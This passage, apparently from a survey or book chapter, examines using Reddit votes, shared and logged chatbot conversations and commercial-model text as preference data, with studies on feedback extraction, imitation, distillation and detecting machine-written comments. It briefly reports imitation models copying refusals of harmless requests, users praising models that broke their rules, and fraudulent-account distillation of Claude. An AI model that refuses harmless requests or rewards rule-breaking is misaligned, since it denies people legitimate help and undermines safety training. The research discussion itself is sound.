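Agreeing with the votes 65% of the time is less impressive if a trivial rule does as well. Before Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths in LitBench, the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs, so always picking the longer story would have matched the votes that often. They discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained without this step scored the longer story much higher in most cases.

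The rule of always picking the longer response is also useful in the blind check. Suppose the votes favour the longer response in 130 of the 200 pairs, and the judges agree with the votes in 104 of those but in only 26 of the other 70. The judges then agree with the votes in 130 of 200 pairs, the same 65% as before. They chose the longer response in 104 + 44 = 148 pairs, so always picking the longer one would match their choices 74% of the time. The judges usually disagreed with the votes when the votes favoured the shorter response, but the builder would learn this only by looking at those 70 pairs separately. The judges may also favour longer responses, which is another reason to ask about correctness on its own.

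Always picking the earlier response works as a baseline for datasets built on raw scores. If it predicts the votes well, the labels may depend heavily on timing, and this is more likely if it predicts the judges' choices badly. The baseline is uninformative for SHP because the timestamp rule never lets the earlier comment win. It therefore scores about zero against the votes, and its score against the judges is just the rate at which they disagree with the votes. A reward model that could see SHP's posting times would reach nearly 100% by always choosing the later comment, so the times must stay out of its input.

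The two questions can show what a subreddit's pairs are good for. If the judges find the voters' choices more helpful but no more correct, the pairs may still teach a model to explain things clearly, but it will have to learn facts from other data. If the judges agree with the voters only about 50% of the time on both questions, there is little reason to keep the pairs.

### When the community's judgement is the goal

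This check treats careful, hired judges as the standard, which some researchers would question. Li and colleagues argue that people who know they are giving an opinion tend to choose the respectable option. When comparing answers to a request for something relaxing to watch, an annotator may prefer the one that suggests *Planet Earth* to the one that suggests *Love Island*, whatever they watch at home. Voters are reading for their own reasons and aren't following a company's guidelines about what a good answer is. They can also far outnumber the small team that labels a typical commercial dataset.

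On this view, a community's collective judgement is worth having for its own sake, and disagreement with paid judges isn't an error. That is clearly right for some purposes. Someone building a tool to rank comments within a forum, or to write stories for its readers, wants to know what those readers like, and should measure success against their votes. (They still have to correct for exposure, because a comment that nobody saw hasn't been judged.)

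Reddit votes are harder to defend as preference data for an assistant that everyone will use. Stanford notes that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries, and that it has no figures for individual subreddits. The people who vote may also differ from the people who read. A company that hires annotators can recruit more women or more people from Nigeria, but Reddit votes are anonymous, so a builder cannot reweight them by gender or country.

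Whether votes are good evidence also depends on the question. Readers of askbaking are a good authority on how sweet people like their cheesecake, and their votes may well be better evidence than the opinions of three hired annotators. But SHP also includes askdocs and legaladvice, where a popular answer can give the wrong dose or omit a filing deadline.

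## Reading preferences from shared and logged chatbot conversations

Shared conversations lack the second response that a preference pair needs. Suppose someone shares a conversation in which ChatGPT explains how to adjust a bicycle's gears. A researcher can read the explanation but often can't tell whether the gears worked afterwards. To make a preference pair, the researcher has to decide whether the reply was good or bad and then get a second reply to compare it with.

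### Where the conversations come from

Most published work uses one of four collections. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures for its own collection and the three earlier ones. An exchange is one user message and the reply to it.

| Collection | How researchers obtained the conversations | Conversations | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Users uploaded them with a browser extension | 94,145 | 3.51 |
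| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors tried out 25 models on a public website | 1,000,000 | 2.02 |
| WildChat | Users got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to logging | 3,199,860 | 1.61 |
| ShareChat | Researchers searched an internet archive for public share links | 142,808 | 4.62 |

Each released record in LMSYS-Chat-1M has one model's replies and no votes, so the dataset does not provide ready-made comparisons. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe it as coming from Chatbot Arena, where visitors see replies from two anonymous models and rank them, but it also includes conversations from a demonstration page for Vicuna.

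Yan and colleagues built ShareChat by searching the Internet Archive for addresses in each chatbot's share-link format, then using an automated browser to open and save the pages. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of them, and the rest come from Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude (only 946 from Claude). ShareChat keeps source citations, visible reasoning and timestamps where a platform displays them.

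### Copying the reply

The simplest approach is to treat sharing as approval and train a model to reproduce the reply. Vicuna's developers did this in 2023 with about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. The loss for a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ is

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the reply's $i$-th token (a word or part of a word) and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Minimising this loss makes every shared reply more likely, whether the user shared it because it was brilliant or because it was ridiculous.

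Vicuna was much better at conversation than LLaMA, the model it started from, but this doesn't show that sharing indicates quality. LLaMA had not been trained to chat at all, so a random sample of ChatGPT's replies might have helped it just as much. (How much such a model learns beyond ChatGPT's style is a separate question.)

Training a model to imitate logged replies can also make it worse if it is already better than the model that wrote them. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, to imitate replies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given to WildChat users. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a model to compare answers to general requests, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

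OpenChat's developers used the model that produced each conversation as a rough label of its quality. Of their roughly 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, about 6,000 came from GPT-4 and the rest from GPT-3.5. They gave GPT-4's replies more weight in training and tagged each conversation with its source. The finished model was always given the GPT-4 tag when people used it, so it answered in the way it had learned to associate with GPT-4.

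Labeling GPT-4's replies as good and GPT-3.5's as bad requires no annotators and doesn't depend on why people shared their conversations. But it ranks GPT-4's worst replies above GPT-3.5's best. The two models also answered different requests, and people who paid for GPT-4 may have given it harder ones, so the label partly reflects the request. It doesn't record the user's opinion of the reply.

### What the next message reveals

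Users often reveal their opinion of a response in their next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts this feedback into five types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and how to fix it, pointing out an error without a fix, asking for clarification, and praise. One author read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found feedback in 77 of them. Of the 101 instances of feedback, only 9 were praise.

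Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cover letter of at most 150 words for a library job, and the chatbot writes 320 words. The user complains that the letter is far too long and should mention the evening classes they teach. The chatbot sends a 140-word letter that mentions the classes. The user replies, "Great, now put it into Welsh."

The complaint points out an error and how to fix it, so the 320-word letter gets a negative label. "Great" is praise, so the 140-word letter gets a positive one. The request for Welsh is a new task and doesn't count as feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale, on which 1 is outright rejection, 2 a correction, 3 continued engagement and 4 clear satisfaction. The 320-word letter would score 2 and the 140-word letter 4.

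Even within WildChat, estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on the definition. Peng and colleagues found complaints or corrections in about 17% of follow-up messages and praise in 1%. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also counted users who refined or clarified their request, and their figures work out to 36% of follow-up messages.

Language models do the classifying because a million conversations are too many to read by hand, but they make many mistakes. In conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had read themselves, the model they used in 2024 marked 134 passages as feedback. Of these, 58 were correct, a precision of 43%, and the model found 57% of the real cases. It never confused praise with complaints. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every follow-up message in a conversation, and it reached 61% precision but found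 only 36% of the feedback.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) got better results in *WildFeedback* when they gave GPT-4o a list of nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. GPT-4o's agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with each other about as much.

### Turning a complaint into a pair

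A preference pair needs two replies, and a label covers only one. In the cover letter example, a builder could pair the 140-word letter with the 320-word one, since both are in the log. But chatbots often fail to fix what the user complained about. When Liu and colleagues scored logged replies with a reward model that could see the complaint, the later reply scored higher than the earlier one in only 58% of cases in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 74% in WildChat.

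Shi and colleagues instead generate a new reply. GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted, for example "keep to the word limit and mention relevant teaching". It then answers the original request, with this summary as an instruction and a reminder that the response should be safe. The new letter becomes the preferred response and the 320-word letter the rejected one. This produced 20,281 pairs from WildChat's 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange.

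In these pairs, a newer model wrote the preferred response and an older one usually wrote the rejected one. A model trained on them may learn to write like GPT-4o without learning much from the complaints. Shi and colleagues also made a version in which the model being trained writes both responses, one with the summary and one without. This removes the difference between models, but the user never saw either response, and the label depends on GPT-4o's summary of a complaint about a third response.

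The complaint may also contain information that wasn't in the request. In the example, the chatbot ignored a word limit it had been given, but the user hadn't yet mentioned the evening classes. If the pair uses only the original request as its prompt, training on it rewards a letter that claims teaching experience the prompt doesn't include. A model trained on enough pairs like this could learn to invent qualifications.

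One solution is to discard complaints that apply to only one person. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to keep only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% of cases passed. Jin and colleagues kept personal preferences and added a summary of the user's habits to the prompt, so that the model learns to follow those preferences only when the prompt describes them.

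### How much the feedback helps

In a 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, training on replies that users praised improved a model only slightly more than training on random replies. They trained Mistral 7B, which had not yet been trained to chat, on about 8,400 praised replies. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers beat the original model's 78% of the time. Training on the same number of random replies gave 75%, so praise accounted for only three points. With two other models as judges, the difference was four and six points.

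Shi and colleagues compared their pairs with pairs based on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which GPT-4 chooses the winner. When the model being trained wrote both responses, their pairs led to higher length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 for all three models tested: 29.0% against 27.2% for Phi 3, 30.1% against 28.8% for LLaMA 3, and 42.6% against 38.3% for Qwen 2. These results modestly favour user feedback, although the two datasets also have different prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, UltraFeedback did slightly better for Qwen 2.

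Liu and colleagues found mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to 20,000 requests at a time and trained two models to imitate those replies. The table shows their results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

| Replies used for training | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna 7B, WildBench | Mistral 7B, WildBench |
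|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replies revised to address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst of any trained model on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already explicit about what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. This is plausible, and it is the same problem as the invented evening classes. But they trained only on the revised replies, not on pairs of revised and rejected replies, so their results don't rule out a benefit from preference pairs.

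Jin and colleagues did use pairs, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the revised replies and DPO as the training method. In held-out WildChat conversations, a judge preferred the model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training, 46.3% after training on replies rewritten from scratch, and 52.0% after training on replies that addressed the complaint. Using the complaints therefore added nearly six points on this test, but only half a point on AlpacaEval 2.0. Ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they didn't judge the version trained on rewrites from scratch.

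These gains relied on a conventional reward model to filter the data. Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that the model scored below the original reply, as well as pairs of low overall quality. Without this filtering, the improvement on real users' requests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Conversation logs may therefore reduce the need for paid comparisons without replacing them, because the filter had to be trained on preference data.

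Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue in their 2026 study that the evaluations are at fault. They had models revise real replies with and without the user's complaint, and checked whether each revision fixed the problem. With the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of problems, up from 70%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 53%, up from 26%. They then looked at cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. A stronger Gemini model, asked which revision was better, picked the right one in just 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. (Ties counted as failures.)

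This probably explains part of Liu and colleagues' negative result, since they compared revisions with a reward model, and a judge that couldn't find the error without the user's help may also miss the correction. But another model decided whether each problem was fixed, and its agreement with human annotators on real conversations was only 0.24 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Agreement was 0.81 on errors that the researchers had planted, and complaints helped there too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models in this study, so the drop on WildBench remains unexplained.

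### Learning without a second reply

It is also possible to avoid pairs altogether. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model directly on 186,000 WildChat replies labelled from 1 to 4. For each reply, the model estimates the probability that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Any two replies to the same request can then be compared by their scores, even though the training data contained no pairs.

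The 8-billion-parameter version did better than eight conventional reward models on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. It ranked 69.7% of those pairs correctly, compared with 62.8% for the best of the others. It did worse on RewardBench, where it scored 86.0% and the best model scored 95.1%, and slightly worse at predicting human choices in PPE-Human. This is an impressive result for free labels, but Peng and colleagues started from Qwen3, which is newer than the models the others were built on, so the labels may not explain all of it.

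Kleine Buening and colleagues don't classify the user's message at all. They show the model the conversation a second time with the user's next message included. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model first gave to the $i$-th token of the original reply, and $q_i$ is the probability it gives once it has seen that message, the training signal for the token is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose the long cover letter begins a third paragraph with "Furthermore". The model assigns this word a probability of 0.08 given only the request, and 0.02 given the complaint about length as well. Then $A_i = \ln(0.02/0.08) \approx -1.39$, and training makes the word less likely in that position. If the user's next message changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so training has little effect on the word's probability.

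Training on 14,000 conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for their feedback improved Qwen3-8B slightly on all five benchmarks. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding requests. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on maths and coding. The method therefore seems less harmed by unfiltered data than Jin and colleagues' rewrites are, but its gains are small.

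### Polite, mistaken and malicious reactions

Users sometimes thank a chatbot that has failed at their task. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models carry out tasks for simulated users and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased those users. In one experiment, the users were customers who could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether their request had gone through. A classifier correctly classified their reactions, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

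The classifier can also mistake politeness for praise. An early version, trained mainly on Peng and colleagues' labels, rated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. In shopping tasks, a later version that still accepted messages from users who were politely giving up ruined three of five models. Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five models close to those trained on true outcomes, but the advantage was gone by day 60, partly because the classifier accepted so few examples. The users were simulated and the models were very small, so the percentages may not carry over to real chatbots.

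Complaints can be wrong too, most obviously when a chatbot has rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints, 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. This raised their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on requests that call for a refusal, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice.

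Liu and colleagues found that in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic and less well written than random ones. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it when it did. A developer who treats all praise as a positive label will therefore reward some replies that safety training is meant to prevent.

### What people choose to share

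Only a minority of users give follow-up feedback, and Shi and colleagues warn that dissatisfied users are more likely to do so. Shared conversations are also selected, because somebody thought they were worth showing to others, and a share link doesn't record why.

ShareChat's conversations are longer than WildChat's, with an average of 4.62 exchanges against 1.61, and the chatbots' replies are about twice as long. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Since nobody had picked out the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations for sharing, the difference in flagging rates between ShareChat and WildChat may have more to do with who used WildChat's free service than with people choosing to share their more respectable conversations.

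Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, compared how users in ShareChat and WildChat respond to claims and recommendations. Users questioned or disputed what the chatbot had said in 30.3% of the relevant replies in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. This is the opposite of what one might expect if people mostly shared conversations that had gone well. But Biswas and Lin point out that the collections also differ in how researchers gathered them, which models they contain and which parts of the interface they preserve. Any of these could account for the difference of five percentage points. Users who ask for a source also aren't necessarily dissatisfied.

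Yan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that sharing a conversation doesn't necessarily mean approving of it. They had a model list what each user wanted and judge whether the chatbot had provided it. The proportion of requests that were fully met ranged from 67% for Perplexity to 88% for Claude. The rest were missed or only partly met, even though users had chosen to make these conversations public. Without unshared conversations for comparison, there is no way to tell whether this is better or worse than usual.

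An audience can change the conversation itself. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public threads in which users of the social network X talked to Grok, and found that the most common topics were mostly political and social disputes. X also shows likes, but these may be a flawed substitute for the missing votes because they may partly measure who wrote a post. Within the same thread, Grok's posts got about 8% fewer likes than people's posts, and Migliarini and colleagues suspect that readers are reluctant to show approval to something without a social identity.

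A fairly simple experiment could show whether sharing indicates a good reply. Researchers would take a random reply from each of several hundred shared conversations, give the same model version the same conversation up to that point, and have it answer again. Judges would then compare the two replies without knowing which one the user had shared. If sharing had nothing to do with quality, each would win half the time. With about 780 pairs, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% for the shared reply. Researchers would do best to run it soon after the conversations, because companies retire old versions of their models. It would also be best to ask people why they are sharing as they create the link, so that researchers could analyse replies shared as jokes separately from those shared because they solved a problem.

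## Text written by commercial models inside the data

Shared conversations and forum threads both contain text from commercial models. In a shared conversation, a company's model wrote every reply, so a developer who trains on it needs to know what the new model will pick up from those replies and whether the company allows the training. On forums, people have been posting chatbot answers since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, usually without saying so, and the main difficulty is finding them.

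### What imitation copies

In early 2023, models such as Vicuna seemed to show that training a small open model on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations could bring it close to ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The data included about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, plus about 37,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and public Discord channels.

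About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

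| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| The broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix had taught the models ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before this training and 81% afterwards, close to the 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain a machine learning algorithm with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right and the imitation model's is completely wrong, but a crowdworker who doesn't know the subject could easily miss this.

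Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that a modest amount of later training mainly teaches it how to express that knowledge. If ChatGPT's reply contains a fact the smaller model never learned, training the model to copy the reply encourages it to guess. This may explain part of the drop in scores on Natural Questions. The test also required exact answers, so a conversational style may also have lowered the scores.

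The title of "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fairly describes training the weak open models of 2023 on a mixture of conversations, but not distillation in general. Even then, 6,000 targeted examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported much stronger results from training open models on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. Most of the examples included worked reasoning, and DeepSeek had filtered out wrong answers. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning instead. The smaller models had copied some of R1's ability as well as its style.

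Shared conversations are much less suitable for this. Nobody has filtered out the wrong answers, and the reasoning is usually missing. Yan and colleagues could save visible reasoning only from Grok and Claude, which account for about 11% of the conversations in ShareChat. The collections are also small by current standards. ShareGPT contains about 330,000 exchanges, while Anthropic says one Chinese company, MiniMax, collected more than 13 million from Claude.

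### Refusals, errors and the wrong name

Imitation models also learn to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues found that this made their models less toxic with training on more ChatGPT replies. It saves developers from writing safety examples, but the models also copy any refusals of harmless requests, stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and factual errors, such as a wrong treaty date in a shared reply.

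The most conspicuous trait is *identity confusion*, in which a model names another company as its developer. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found it in 7 of 27 models in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. In an earlier case, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it and referred a user who asked for technical details to OpenAI's website. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed overlapping training data. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, and some named more than one.

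The two studies give different explanations for why some models identify themselves as other models. Li, Zhuang and colleagues attribute it to hallucination, because the confused models' outputs differed substantially from those of the models they named. *Just Ask* attributes it to the amount of text from prominent developers in the fine-tuning data. Both explanations can be true. Comparing outputs can reveal that a company is reselling someone else's model, but a model with its own way of writing can still have learned the name "ChatGPT" from a few thousand replies. It could also have learned the name from ordinary web pages, so a wrong name is weak evidence that a developer deliberately distilled a competitor's model.

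### Whether the providers' terms bind a downloader

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Business terms* contain a similar ban. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) collected other examples. Microsoft's terms for Copilot were broader and ruled out using its data to improve any other AI service. A university's reward model that doesn't compete with OpenAI might therefore be acceptable under OpenAI's terms but not under Microsoft's. Meta banned the use of Llama 2's output to improve other language models, then dropped the ban with Llama 3.1. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) found substantial differences between five providers' terms in November 2025, including in how they restrict researchers.

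Someone who downloads ShareGPT may not have agreed to any of these terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that a contract binds only the people who made it, whereas copyright applies to everyone. AI companies generally let users share their conversations, so uploading one probably didn't break the contract either. A downloader who has a ChatGPT account has accepted OpenAI's terms, but it is unclear whether the ban covers replies that other people received.

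The ban may be hard to enforce even against a direct customer. Most model output probably has no copyright, and providers often disclaim ownership of it. A contract that stops people from copying such text gives the provider something close to the copyright that federal law withholds. Courts disagree about when federal law overrides such contracts, as they do in Reddit's cases. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, providers had suspended accounts, but none had sued to enforce its terms.

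They also think the bans are unfair. Developers trained their models on other people's text and defend this as fair use, then use contracts to stop competitors from training on the models' output. Anthropic is in a particularly awkward position, given Reddit's contract claim against it.

The providers' strongest argument is about how competitors get access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that Anthropic and other developers use on their own models. The company accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which gave DeepSeek reward scores as well as text to copy. Anthropic argues that this lets competitors acquire abilities for a fraction of what they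 cost to develop, and that the copies probably lack its safeguards.

The argument about cost is strong, because few companies will pay for research that rivals can copy immediately. The argument about safeguards depends on what the competitor copies. Gudibande and colleagues' models learned to refuse from general conversations, but a dataset of coding tasks would contain few refusals. Neither argument has much bearing on a researcher who downloads an old public dataset without opening a fraudulent account.

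### The dispute over distillation

The dispute became prominent in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

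Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the United States of a double standard. Anthropic also calls the technique legitimate, so the disagreement is about access and scale.

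American policy has so far consisted mostly of warnings and proposals. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a bill introduced in October. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass another, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. As of October, the government had not put the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended in November that the government penalize illicit extraction. Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

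One of the advisory's recommendations, that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, could affect public datasets. Anthropic says that resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so some ordinary users might receive altered replies and share them. A dataset builder could not tell from the conversation that the provider had deliberately made the answer less useful.

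### How much forum text is machine-written

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for generated text in 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, because detectors work better on longer text, which left 9 million of 38 million. Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a small language model to calculate

$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

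where $p(x)$ is the probability of the text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of altered versions of it. Language models tend to choose words that other language models also find likely, so a high $d$ suggests generated text.

With a strict threshold of 0.99, they found little generated text overall, but the share was much higher in some subreddits and months. The flagged share of comments reached 6.3% in askscience in July 2023 and 8.5% in teenagers in February 2023, while it never exceeded 1.3% in politics. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubled their estimate of the total, so the figures depend heavily on the threshold chosen.

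They also found flagged comments in the teenagers subreddit from before ChatGPT, often repetitive and without punctuation. They suspect older text generators, but false alarms seem at least as likely. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts from before ChatGPT, which is below its known false-alarm rate and suggests that almost none of them were generated. La Cava and colleagues cite that study's later estimate as about 2.5% for Reddit and roughly 40% for Medium and Quora. Subtracting the earlier 1.3% leaves little more than 1% for Reddit. Generated text is a much bigger concern for anyone who uses recent Quora answers as preference data.

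These estimates may miss text from newer models. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT reliably detected only GPT-4o's writing in comments, while another detector, Binoculars, also detected Claude Sonnet 4's. Fast-DetectGPT's results showed generated comments becoming 5.7% less common in information-seeking communities relative to others, but Binoculars did not confirm this. Neither result suggests that generated answers are accumulating faster where people ask for information. But both compare groups of communities, so they don't rule out a rise across all of Reddit.

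Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch. Its moderators said that too many of the answers were wrong but looked plausible, and that people could produce them faster than volunteers could check them. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop relying on AI detectors, which it believed had led them to suspend innocent users. Many moderators went on strike that June. The ban probably keeps some generated answers out, but it also makes the share that remains harder to estimate, because people who break the rule have a reason to disguise what they post.

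### What a vote on generated text means

Suppose someone asks on a baking forum why their loaf sank. Within two minutes, another user pastes in a chatbot's list of seven possible causes. Forty minutes later, a baker looks at the photograph and says the dough rose for too long. If the list gets more votes, a reward model trained on raw scores will learn to prefer it, and the builder may think people wrote both answers.

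Before chatbots, a long, well-organised answer took some effort to write, so readers had reason to treat it as a sign of care. Now it takes almost none. If readers keep rewarding that style, a reward model trained on their votes will learn to prefer chatbot prose, even though the votes were supposed to provide independent human judgement. If readers recognise the style and downvote it, the model may learn to penalise lists even when they are correct. When chatbots wrote both answers, the vote can still be a real human judgement, but the comparison contains no example of human expertise.

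The timestamp rule adds a further distortion because chatbot answers can be posted very quickly. In the baking thread, the rule keeps the pair only if the baker, who posted later, outscores the chatbot's list. Over many threads, this would tend to keep the cases where people outscore chatbots and drop the others.

La Cava and colleagues compared votes on comments flagged as machine-written with votes on human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. The difference was significant in 26, and the flagged comments scored higher in 25 of those, including ten months in a relationship advice subreddit. The flagged comments were also longer, and the comparison didn't match comments by topic or author popularity, so the result doesn't show that readers prefer chatbot text.

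The share of pairs with a generated comment is larger than the share of comments that are generated. If 10% of comments are generated and spread at random, $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of pairs contain at least one, including 1% that contain two.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated comments (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 comments are generated, it flags 90 of those and 45 of the 900 human comments, so only two-thirds of its 135 flags are correct.

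The share of correct flags falls as generated text gets rarer. If 20 of the 1,000 comments are generated, the detector correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 49, so only 27% of its flags are right. Deleting everything it flags would remove nearly three human comments for every generated one. Detectors are also more likely to flag people who write predictably, so the deletions would remove a disproportionate share of their comments.

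The same detector is more useful for estimating the total. If it flags a share $f$ of all comments, the generated share is

$$\frac{f - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

In the first example this gives $(0.135 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 0.10$, the correct answer. But a builder has to measure both rates on comments from the same forum, and recall may fall when people switch to a new chatbot.

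### Cutoff dates, deletions and source labels

A cutoff date avoids most of these problems. SHP takes only posts from before 2023, and Stanford describes its text as human-written. A little chatbot text could still be included, because the cutoff admits posts from the first month after ChatGPT's launch. The stated rule also covers only posts, so some comments may date from early 2023. SHP records when each comment appeared, so a user can drop any pair with a comment from after 29 November 2022 and will probably lose very little data. On Stack Exchange, a builder should also check the edit history, since someone can replace an old answer's text with a chatbot's and keep its votes.

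The main drawback of a cutoff is that the data become outdated. They contain no questions about software, laws or medical guidance that appeared later, and a reward model trained on them may score obsolete advice above current advice. A builder who needs recent answers could use the older pairs for general training and pay people to check a smaller set of new ones.

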